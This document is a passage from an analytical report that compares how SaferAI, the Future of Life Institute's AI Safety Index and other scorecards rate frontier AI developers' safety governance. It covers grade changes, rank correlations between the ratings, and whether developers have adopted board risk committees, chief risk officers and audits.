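| Meta | D- | D+ |
| xAI | C- | F |

Anthropic's grade fell from A- to B, and its lead over the next-best developer halved from two whole letters to one. But the evidence on its governance hardly got worse. The 2026 grading sheet describes the same structure as in Summer 2025 and lists no new case of retaliation, and Anthropic expanded the channels through which employees can report breaches of its safety policy. Reviewers may have become stricter, or their disappointment with Anthropic's weaker pause commitments may have affected this grade too. The lower grade is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's governance declined.

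xAI's fall from a C- to an F partly corrects an earlier mistake. The company gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Anthropic's, in May 2024, but this became public only in August 2025, a month after the Summer 2025 edition. The reviewers who gave xAI the C- therefore probably believed it still had that status. But xAI also changed between the two grades. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it stopped answering the questionnaire.

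The Summer 2026 scorecard compares only overall grades with those from Winter 2025. Meta rose from a D to a D+. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, Z.ai from a D to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from a D to an F. The other three companies in both editions kept their grades.

The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators, 35 of which come from the Winter 2025 edition. The two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. They can lower a company's overall grade even if the company hasn't changed, but they don't directly affect its governance grade.

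The panel matters more for governance. Trager was the only new member in Summer 2026, but with so few reviewers, one replacement can change a grade. If five people grade a domain and one who would have given an A- is replaced by one who gives a C, the average falls by 0.34, enough to turn a B into a B-. Reviewers also set their own weights, so the same person may judge the same facts differently a year later.

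The grading sheets also changed in the Summer 2026 edition, when reviewers were shown what new laws in California, New York and Illinois require, including an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute intended this as context, not as a grading standard. But reviewers who have read the requirements may now see a voluntary policy that seemed generous in 2025 as the legal minimum.

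For these reasons, a difference between two companies in the same edition is more meaningful than a change in one company's grade between editions. The same panel graded both companies at the same time, with the same sheets.

### What the index recommends

The Index's most specific governance recommendations are for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All of these recommendations address gaps in the companies' safety frameworks, so following them would not necessarily raise a company's grade for governance and accountability.

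The AI Safety Index recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. This change would address a weakness, since leaders who want to launch can overrule the people who object.

It would also turn an advisory body into one that makes decisions, so somebody else would have to challenge the group. A complete ban on overriding the group could stop leaders from being more cautious than their advisers. A narrower rule would avoid both problems by letting leaders delay a launch on their own authority, but requiring the consent of the board's Safety and Security Committee to release a model against the group's advice.

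Google DeepMind should establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Its framework allows an external release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't identify that function. The Future of Life Institute also says it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. Large majorities in the 2023 expert survey endorsed a chief risk officer and both internal and third-party governance audits, so this recommendation has the most survey support.

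For Meta, the index recommends "auditing mechanisms for the safety framework". Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing and safeguards, approves releases, and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the risk assessments. An auditor outside that chain of command would be valuable because the risk director reports to the person who approves releases. The recommendation doesn't specify whether the auditor should be internal or external, or what an audit should cover, so Meta could satisfy it with a yearly check of paperwork. The index also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers at Meta.

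The AI Safety Index makes no recommendation about Anthropic's governance structures, even though the company's outside reviews cover only procedures. It recommends that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai start by publishing a safety framework and a governance structure.

The advice to xAI is the most puzzling. Reviewers found that its framework names no one with the authority to make release decisions and no advisory, audit or oversight body. The recommendations include building a substantial safety team, testing for more dangerous capabilities and tying the results to binding safeguards, but not appointing anyone to enforce those safeguards.

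## Do the ratings agree, and what do they measure?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agree that Anthropic has the strongest governance of the developers they both rate, with OpenAI second. They rank Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in opposite orders. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for part of its index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be.

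### The smaller scorecards

In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices in nine categories. Six companies published their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared these policies with the recommended practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the results.

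Fifteen researchers took part. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for maybe meeting it and none for not meeting it. The maximum was 84 points. Anthropic got 82% of the points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

These results are out of date. At the time of the review, only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy, and the other five companies have since published frameworks of their own. The review also covered little of the companies' governance structures. Its comments mention outside auditors, but not board committees, risk officers or internal audit.

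Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of the 2023 review, ran the website AI Lab Watch alone. He listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, collected public information on whether they were taking them, and weighted each action by how important he thought it was. In May 2025 he announced in his newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*, that a completely new scorecard had replaced his 2024 version. By September 2025 he had stopped maintaining the site, so its scores are out of date too.

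One category in Stein-Perlman (2025) was planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that making them safe is hard. Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. No company scored above 5% in another category, preparing to protect model weights from the most capable attackers. Both categories are about how ready a company is for more dangerous models. They contain at most indirect evidence on who makes decisions there and who checks them.

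*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a rubric but does not grade any company with it. Stelling and colleagues summarise the rubric as having seven criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. They object that the criteria are too general to specify which practices would satisfy them. Two graders could agree that a framework should be robust but disagree about whether it needs an internal auditor. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their own 65 criteria to do well on the rubric too, but testing this would require grading the same twelve documents with the rubric.

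### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The table shows overall results for the companies that appear in at least two of the three broadest comparisons.

| Developer | 2023 review | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 48% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
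| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% | – |

Anthropic comes first in all three ratings. Its lower score from SaferAI (34%, compared with 82% in the 2023 review) doesn't mean that it got worse, because the two ratings use different standards. The 2023 review compared companies with a government list of practices for AI developers, while SaferAI compares them with industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

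The ratings differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead, with 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the index also places Google DeepMind well ahead.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating counts. SaferAI gives credit for explicit commitments in a framework. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and maps how each catastrophe could happen. This earned Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve developers. Meta also made more detailed commitments to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other ratings also count things outside the framework, including safety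 research and the reports that accompany new models, where Google DeepMind does better.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement rather than contradict each other. That is mostly right, but SaferAI's ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind is close to a tie. Meta's four dimension scores average 21.25%, and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%. Meta leads on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and governance, while Google DeepMind leads by seven points on risk treatment, which includes security and safeguards. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. SaferAI's result is therefore better read as showing that the two companies are about equal on paper than as a finding that Meta manages risk better.

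### A rank correlation on governance

SaferAI's risk governance score and the index's governance and accountability grade measure different things despite their similar names. SaferAI's score mostly covers decision-making, advice, audit and oversight, while the index's grade mostly covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Comparing them shows whether companies that do well on one also tend to do well on the other.

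Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* companies without ties, where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Five developers appear in both ratings.

| Developer | SaferAI, December 2025 | Rank | Index, Summer 2026 | Rank | *d*² |
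|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 1 | B | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 2 | C | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5 | C- | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 15% | 4 | D+ | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 16% | 3 | F | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 120 = 0.6.

Five companies are too few to establish the moderate agreement that a coefficient of 0.6 suggests. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 21 match a given ranking at least this well, so two unrelated rankings would produce a coefficient of 0.6 or more about 18% of the time.

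All of the agreement also comes from the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The coefficient is 0.2 if either one is removed, and −1 for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI alone.

The order of those three in SaferAI's rating depends on a gap of only four points. Google DeepMind scored zero on the criterion for a board risk committee. If it had scored 50%, its governance score would have been five points higher, it would have come third, and the coefficient would have been 0.9. A difference this easy to reverse is not evidence that the two ratings contradict each other about these companies.

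The evidence also comes from different dates. SaferAI scored frameworks as they stood in late 2025, while the index used evidence up to June 2026, after Anthropic and Meta had replaced theirs. Earlier editions of the index allow comparisons closer in date. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet for the Summer 2025 index, lists percentages for the five developers. These follow SaferAI's criteria and weights and appear to be SaferAI's own scores from that time. The Winter 2025 index, with evidence up to 8 November 2025, is closest in date to SaferAI's December scores. In the table below, companies with the same grade share the average of their ranks, and each coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The companies are in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI.

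| SaferAI governance scores | Index governance grades | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: 48, 38, 16, 15, 23 | Summer 2025: A-, C-, D, D-, C- | 0.97 |
| December 2025: 49, 35, 12, 15, 16 | Winter 2025: B-, C+, C-, D, D | 0.67 |
| December 2025: 49, 35, 12, 15, 16 | Summer 2026: B, C, C-, D+, F | 0.60 |

Matching the dates more closely barely changes the December result, so the gap in time is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. The first row shows that the coefficient is unstable. The two ratings agreed almost perfectly in mid-2025, and the later drop is mainly due to xAI. The index's reviewers had given xAI a C- in mid-2025, probably because they did not know that it had given up its status as a benefit corporation, so the close agreement at that time rested partly on a mistake.

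Adding more companies would not help much. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have governance grades in the index but no framework for SaferAI to score. Counting each of them as a zero would give a coefficient of 0.72 for nine companies, but mainly because companies that publish little do badly in both ratings. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, and those scores would be a better match for the Summer 2026 grades.

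### Shared criteria, evidence and people

The index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's work directly, though the Future of Life Institute has described the arrangement in different ways. Its Winter 2025 report says in one place that SaferAI analyzed the frameworks, and in another that the index took only SaferAI's indicators and left all scoring to its own reviewers. The Summer 2026 report explains more clearly that SaferAI supplied the indicators and the evidence it had collected, while the reviewers decided the grades.

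The index does not copy SaferAI's scores, but agreement in this domain is still weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. If SaferAI overlooks a passage in which a company gives its auditors access to test results, the index's reviewers may never see it, and both ratings would then be too low. Likewise, if SaferAI's criteria give too much credit for committees that achieve little, the reviewers may do the same because they start from the same list.

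For example, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10% for internal audit, and the index's reviewers criticised the company for having no internal or external audit mechanism. These findings are not fully independent, because the reviewers were looking at evidence that SaferAI had helped to collect.

The two ratings also agree more closely on safety frameworks than on governance and accountability. SaferAI's overall ranking of the five developers has a correlation of 0.9 with their Summer 2026 grades for safety frameworks, differing only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. The correlation with their governance and accountability grades is 0.6. With five developers, that gap could easily be chance, but shared criteria and evidence would also produce it.

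The governance and accountability domain is more independent, since the institute researched whistleblowing policies with help from a different organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Some evidence still counts in both ratings, however. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust earned the company 75% on one of SaferAI's oversight criteria and is also a main reason for its good record on company structure in the index.

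These projects overlap in other ways too. The index's existential safety domain uses AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research. Jonas Schuett led the 2023 expert survey and co-wrote the unapplied rubric, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thank him for comments on their review. SaferAI's criteria include many practices that the survey's respondents endorsed. None of this is improper in a small field, and much of it is openly acknowledged. But if these researchers share a mistake, such as overestimating how much formal committees matter, several of the ratings could repeat it.

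### What a score can miss

A rating is valid to the extent that it measures what its readers think it measures. Most readers of a governance score probably want to know how well a company would handle a dangerous model, but the raters mostly see documents.

Even a careful reading of a company's documents can misjudge its practices. In the 2023 review, Anthropic lost points mainly on its control of training data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought the company had misread the government's question as being about users' data, so it never described how it collected or audited its training data. The lost points are a fair criticism of Anthropic's answer but poor evidence about its data practices. Microsoft lost points because it referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished.

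The final text of a framework may also not show important changes from earlier drafts. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version, from August 2025, left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft thresholds in cyber tests. Someone who scored only the final text could penalise xAI for missing thresholds, but would not learn that Grok 4 had exceeded the earlier ones.

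The Future of Life Institute looks at more than frameworks, and its evidence on dismissals and legal disputes is closer to what companies do in practice. But it acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For example, companies rarely publish how much they invest in protecting their model weights, so the institute can't assess that. It looks instead at a different question, how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models.

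Finding that a commitment exists also doesn't show that it is any good. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve published frameworks, while SaferAI's median governance score for the same twelve developers was 20%. These results can both be right, because METR recorded whether a topic was present and SaferAI scored how fully each document covered it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could define its danger thresholds in detail, score well, and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

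Within a single rating, a company can get credit for its commitments and criticism for its practice. The index lists Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits as a strength of its framework. But in the risk assessment domain, where reviewers look at what companies have done, they noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Both can be true because the commitments concern compliance with procedures and reviews of risk reports, while the criticism concerns the tests of Anthropic's models. A reader who saw only the first statement would think that outsiders check much more than they do.

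A score also doesn't measure how long a commitment will last. SaferAI gave its highest overall score to a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced within months with one that weakened its promise to pause. One reviewer for the index thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a B- in Summer 2026. The rise may be tiny, since its Winter average was 2.65 and a B- starts at 2.7, but the retreat did not lower the grade by much.

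Stelling and colleagues describe the peer ceiling as a chance for substantial safety improvement, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They do not test that assumption. Researchers could test it by following companies over several years and checking whether those with higher scores kept more of their commitments, found problems earlier or had fewer serious incidents. The statistical evidence would be weak with only twelve companies and changing frameworks, but even a careful record of kept and broken commitments would help.

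Press coverage can also make claims that the method doesn't support. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported on the Winter 2025 index. The headline closely follows the Future of Life Institute's own summary, which said companies' practices fell short of emerging standards such as the EU Code of Practice. But the institute gave reviewers the Code only as context. The reviewers did not measure each company against the Code's requirements, so the grades cannot show which companies would meet them.

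### Weights and disagreement among reviewers

Every overall score depends on someone's view of what matters most. The 2023 review gave all 42 practices equal weight, which is also a judgement. Conducting safety research counted as much as being ready to withdraw a model in an emergency. All six companies met the first practice and none met the second. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the practice on research was too vague. They published their spreadsheet so that readers could enter different scores and see the effect.

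Stein-Perlman was the most openly doubtful about his own scoring. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That is a reasonable defence of rough scores, but it doesn't justify reading much into small differences between them.

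For the index, the number of reviewers matters as well as their weights. In Winter 2025 the institute required at least three grades per domain, but it did not publish how many it received. Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so three reviewers could not have produced Anthropic's average of 2.65 for safety frameworks, because their grades would have had to add up to 7.95. A panel would need at least six reviewers to produce all eight companies' averages in that domain.

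If there were six reviewers, their grades added up to 15.9 for Anthropic, 15.3 for OpenAI and 14.7 for Google DeepMind. Each total is 0.6 below the one before it, which is the difference between a B+ and a B-. If one reviewer had raised OpenAI's grade by that much, it would have tied with Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent. Publishing the individual grades without names would let readers see how much reviewers disagree, with little loss of confidentiality.

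### The raters' own positions

The people who rate AI companies usually have views on what those companies should do. Stein-Perlman wrote on his site that he worried powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded from their results that regulation was needed. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Two of the index's seven reviewers founded organisations: David Krueger founded Evitable, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for the regulation of AI.

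Strong views do not make a rating wrong, and people who study these companies closely may have formed their views from the evidence. The problem is more serious when raters score companies on whether they share the raters' position. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement that the institute itself issued in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire.

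A company could reject the statement and still have an excellent internal auditor. But the effect on grades should be small. Both indicators are among the ten in the information sharing domain, so with equal weights, together they would make up about 3% of the overall grade and none of the governance grade.

Raters' views on openly released models can have a larger effect. Meta's low score in the 2023 review came mainly from weak results on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, and at the time Meta was a prominent defender of publishing weights for anyone to download. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that open release was contested. The review's standard came from the government, which had written that open release leaves a developer with fewer ways to prevent misuse. A rater who thinks open models make outside scrutiny easier would have given Meta a better score on the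 same facts.

### Credit for publishing more

All of these ratings favour companies that publish a lot. Amazon's short 2023 policy lost points because it did not mention risk management, model cards or third-party audits. In the index, four companies without a safety framework still got some credit for signing voluntary commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

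There is a good argument for rewarding publication, because a regulator or an employee can't hold a company to a rule that nobody outside management has seen. But the reward also encourages companies to write impressive policies, since a company that wants a better score can hire a skilled policy writer sooner than it can build an independent audit team. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may prompt commitments made mainly for reputation.

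SaferAI's switch to reading only frameworks reduces one form of this bias. To reduce another, the institute has given reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation since Winter 2025, so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by whether they follow the Western practice of publishing voluntary policies. The summary helps reviewers interpret missing documents, but they can't learn from it what a company does internally.

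### How the companies have responded

The most consistent record of how companies respond to being rated is whether they answer the institute's questionnaire. Five of eight companies did in Winter 2025 and five of nine in Summer 2026. Meta did not reply in 2025 but did in 2026, after the institute recommended it. In 2026, xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began.

Replying to the questionnaire can improve a company's grade. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+ between the two editions, while xAI's fell from a C to a D. But replies can't explain every change, because Google DeepMind's grade in this domain rose from a C to a B- although it answered both times, and DeepSeek's fell from a C- to a D- although it answered neither time.

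Companies can also respond by working with the raters, as G42 did when SaferAI helped to write its framework.

A company that believes its practice is better than its score could publish more promises, or it could let an outside auditor confirm what it does and publish the conclusion. Stelling and colleagues accept that third-party audits can hold a company accountable even where its public commitments are not firm, and they give credit for such audits on some criteria.

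## Which endorsed practices have developers adopted?

By late 2026, several developers had adopted two of the six governance structures that experts endorsed in 2023: a public statement about how they make major decisions, and a board risk committee. There is partial evidence that developers use risk officers, audits and enterprise risk management, but no documented case of a central risk function that coordinates all of a developer's risks.

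In the table, "the five" are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the developers that SaferAI counts as having the most capable models.

| Structure | Experts who agreed, 2023 | Main evidence of adoption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement about governance structure | 87% | All twelve frameworks from 2025 cover accountability, but only some name who approves a release | Adopted by several |
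| Board risk committee | 81% | Anthropic, Naver and OpenAI have one | Adopted by several |
| Third-party governance audits | 86% | Anthropic and G42 promise outside checks of compliance | Adopted in part |
| Chief risk officer | 79% | Anthropic has a similar officer, who also approves releases | Adopted in part |
| Internal audit | 86% | Microsoft and G42 mention it in their frameworks, but there is no documented case among the five | Adopted in part |
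| Enterprise risk management | 57% | OpenAI draws on general risk standards for some of its risks | Adopted in part |
| Central risk function | Not asked | NVIDIA comes closest, with teams whose roles it does not spell out | Not documented |

To measure how far practice lags behind expert opinion, it makes more sense to count the developers that have a structure, and state what counts as having it, than to subtract SaferAI's scores from the survey percentages. The percentages are shares of respondents who support a practice, while the scores are ratings of what developers have written. For internal audit, subtracting the median score of 0% from 86% support gives a gap of 86 points. If every developer added a paragraph on internal audit that SaferAI rated at 50%, the gap would shrink to 36 points even if no developer hired an auditor. The gap would also grow if a new survey found 95% support,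 even if developers changed nothing.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025, checking each for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
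| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Accountability appears in every framework partly because METR defines it broadly, as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms". A company that plans to explore external oversight can therefore be listed the same way as one that already has a board committee.

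The halting conditions are more informative about whether oversight can work. Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA have an accountability section but no conditions for halting deployment. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no conditions for halting development. Naver's board or risk management committee makes the final decision on a release, but its framework does not commit the company to stop training a dangerous model, so its directors would have to judge for themselves when to do so.

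Several of these documents have changed since METR's comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Meta replaced its framework in April. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how it meets new legal requirements, but its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and still describes how it governs releases. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

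The next table shows who has a say in release decisions at the five developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers evidence up to June 2026.

| Developer | Officer or body | Reports to | Can it stop a release? | Is it independent of the builders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Yes, by withholding approval | Not stated |
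| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | – | Their approval is necessary only in special cases | The trust is, but the board includes executives |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | No, it makes recommendations | Partly, since its members lead various departments |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Yes, it can delay one | Yes, as a committee above management |
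| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Not stated | Yes | No, the same officer oversees testing and safeguards |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer | No such power stated | No, because of this reporting line |
| xAI | None named | – | – | – |

Of the five developers, only OpenAI is known to have given a named body above management the power to delay an ordinary release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve beforehand only if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

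*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes that exception as covering decisions based partly on marginal risk. Version 3.4 applies it more narrowly, only when the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role". The policy does not specify who judges whether it does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably will, so they would be judging whether their own decision needs someone else's approval.

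### Does OpenAI's committee count as a board risk committee?

One statement in the 2023 survey was about a permanent board committee that oversees risk management. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversees major model releases and can delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns. This goes beyond the survey statement, which did not mention any power over releases.

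The first of two reasons for doubt is that the committee is at least one step removed from the companies that answer to regulators. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* places it on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee severe risks in Europe.

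This matters little if the foundation really controls the business. A committee at the top of the group is more independent because it is further from the people who want to launch, but it may also hear about problems later.

The second doubt, about how often the committee gets involved, is more serious. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, is less definite. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which makes this check on the reviews optional.

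OpenAI's committee should still count because it has existed for more than two years, belongs to the board that controls the company, and has a stated power to delay a release. Whether it uses that power in practice is a separate question.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, as shown in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed this document, which US companies submit before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's policy does not mention the committee or give it any part in release decisions.

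The number of developers with a board risk committee therefore depends on the definition:

| What the committee needs | Among the five | Including Naver |
|---|---|---|
| To sit on the board of the developer or of the body that controls it | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 3 |
| To sit on the developer's own board | 1 (Anthropic) | 2 |
| To have a documented power over releases | 1 (OpenAI) | 2 |
| To sit on the developer's own board and have a documented power over releases | 0 | 1 |

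Naver is the only developer that meets every version, and its models are not among the most capable. The first row is closest to what the experts endorsed, but the third is more relevant to whether directors could stop a dangerous launch.

Rating frameworks alone can miss practices that developers have adopted. SaferAI would give Anthropic no credit for its committee, because the company disclosed the committee to investors but not in its safety policy.

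The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more explicit powers than this committee. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval to select the reviewers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can also elect and remove a majority of the directors, though it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. None of the 2023 survey's six governance statements described a body like the trust, so its existence does not show that Anthropic adopted a practice the experts had endorsed.

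### Does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer count as a chief risk officer?

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a part in almost every stage of its policy. The officer:

- proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it
- makes sure that staff carry it out and have enough resources to do so
- checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against it
- approves decisions to develop or deploy models
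- receives reports that somebody has broken the policy.

The officer and the chief executive also decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

The survey's statement requires only a senior executive who is responsible for risk management. The Responsible Scaling Officer meets that description, although the policy covers only catastrophic risks. The policy calls the officer "a designated member of staff", but the officer is senior enough to share the final decision with the chief executive.

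In the three lines model, however, a chief risk officer would challenge release decisions rather than make them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the rule, approves releases under it jointly with the chief executive, and is responsible for making sure that everyone follows it. The company's policy doesn't state to whom the officer reports or what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree. Presumably either can block a release, but this is important enough that the policy should state it.

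Anthropic has reduced the conflict in one respect by letting employees report a breach to an executive who does not work under the officer. At least one board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct, and the board gets quarterly updates on all reports. These channels help if the officer breaks the policy, but less if the officer follows every step and still makes a bad decision, because employees would then have no breach to report.

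Anthropic's officer therefore counts as a chief risk officer under the survey's definition but not under the three lines model, so the five developers have one chief risk officer by the first definition and none by the second. A still looser definition would add Meta's Chief AI Officer. If approving releases does not disqualify someone from the role, the best reason to exclude Meta is that Anthropic created its post to carry out a safety policy, whereas a chief AI officer has many other goals, some of which depend on launching models.

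It is hard to identify a single officer responsible for managing risk at OpenAI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness, a Chief Information Security Officer, a Chief Compliance Officer and a General Counsel among those who can propose changes to it. But it assigns responsibility for risk management to two companies in the group, not to any of these people. In September 2026, Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described Amelia Glaese as the vice president overseeing OpenAI's safety work and Saachi Jain as the person who oversees safety. The two may work at different levels of the same team. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing who is responsible for what.

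### Internal reviews and outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to review their own practices, but neither promises an independent audit team that reports to the board. Anthropic says it will "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't specify who conducts the review or who sees the result. OpenAI promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews, and says it will assess at least once a year whether its legal framework is still adequate. But lawyers and compliance staff help management follow the rules, so they are badly placed to judge whether management's system works.

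The index's reviewers found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind and no audit body at xAI, and the index recommends that Meta introduce one. Google DeepMind and Meta belong to listed companies that presumably already have internal auditors, so they lack only a documented assignment to examine decisions about dangerous models. Internal audit counts as partly adopted because of Microsoft and G42.

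Outside checks have developed further, particularly at Anthropic, which has promised two kinds. One is a roughly annual compliance review, which version 3.4 of its policy keeps. The review is the closest match to the survey's third-party governance audit, but it still covers only procedures.

The other is an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company introduced in version 3.0 and publishes every three to six months. GovAI explains that these go further than system cards because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for proceeding. Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions. They judge whether it contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, which claims they disagree with, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential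 information.

This review is more demanding than the procedural one, but it is compulsory only in two cases. One is when the trust asks for it. The other is when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

The review also comes late. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board first saw the report, and even longer after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this.

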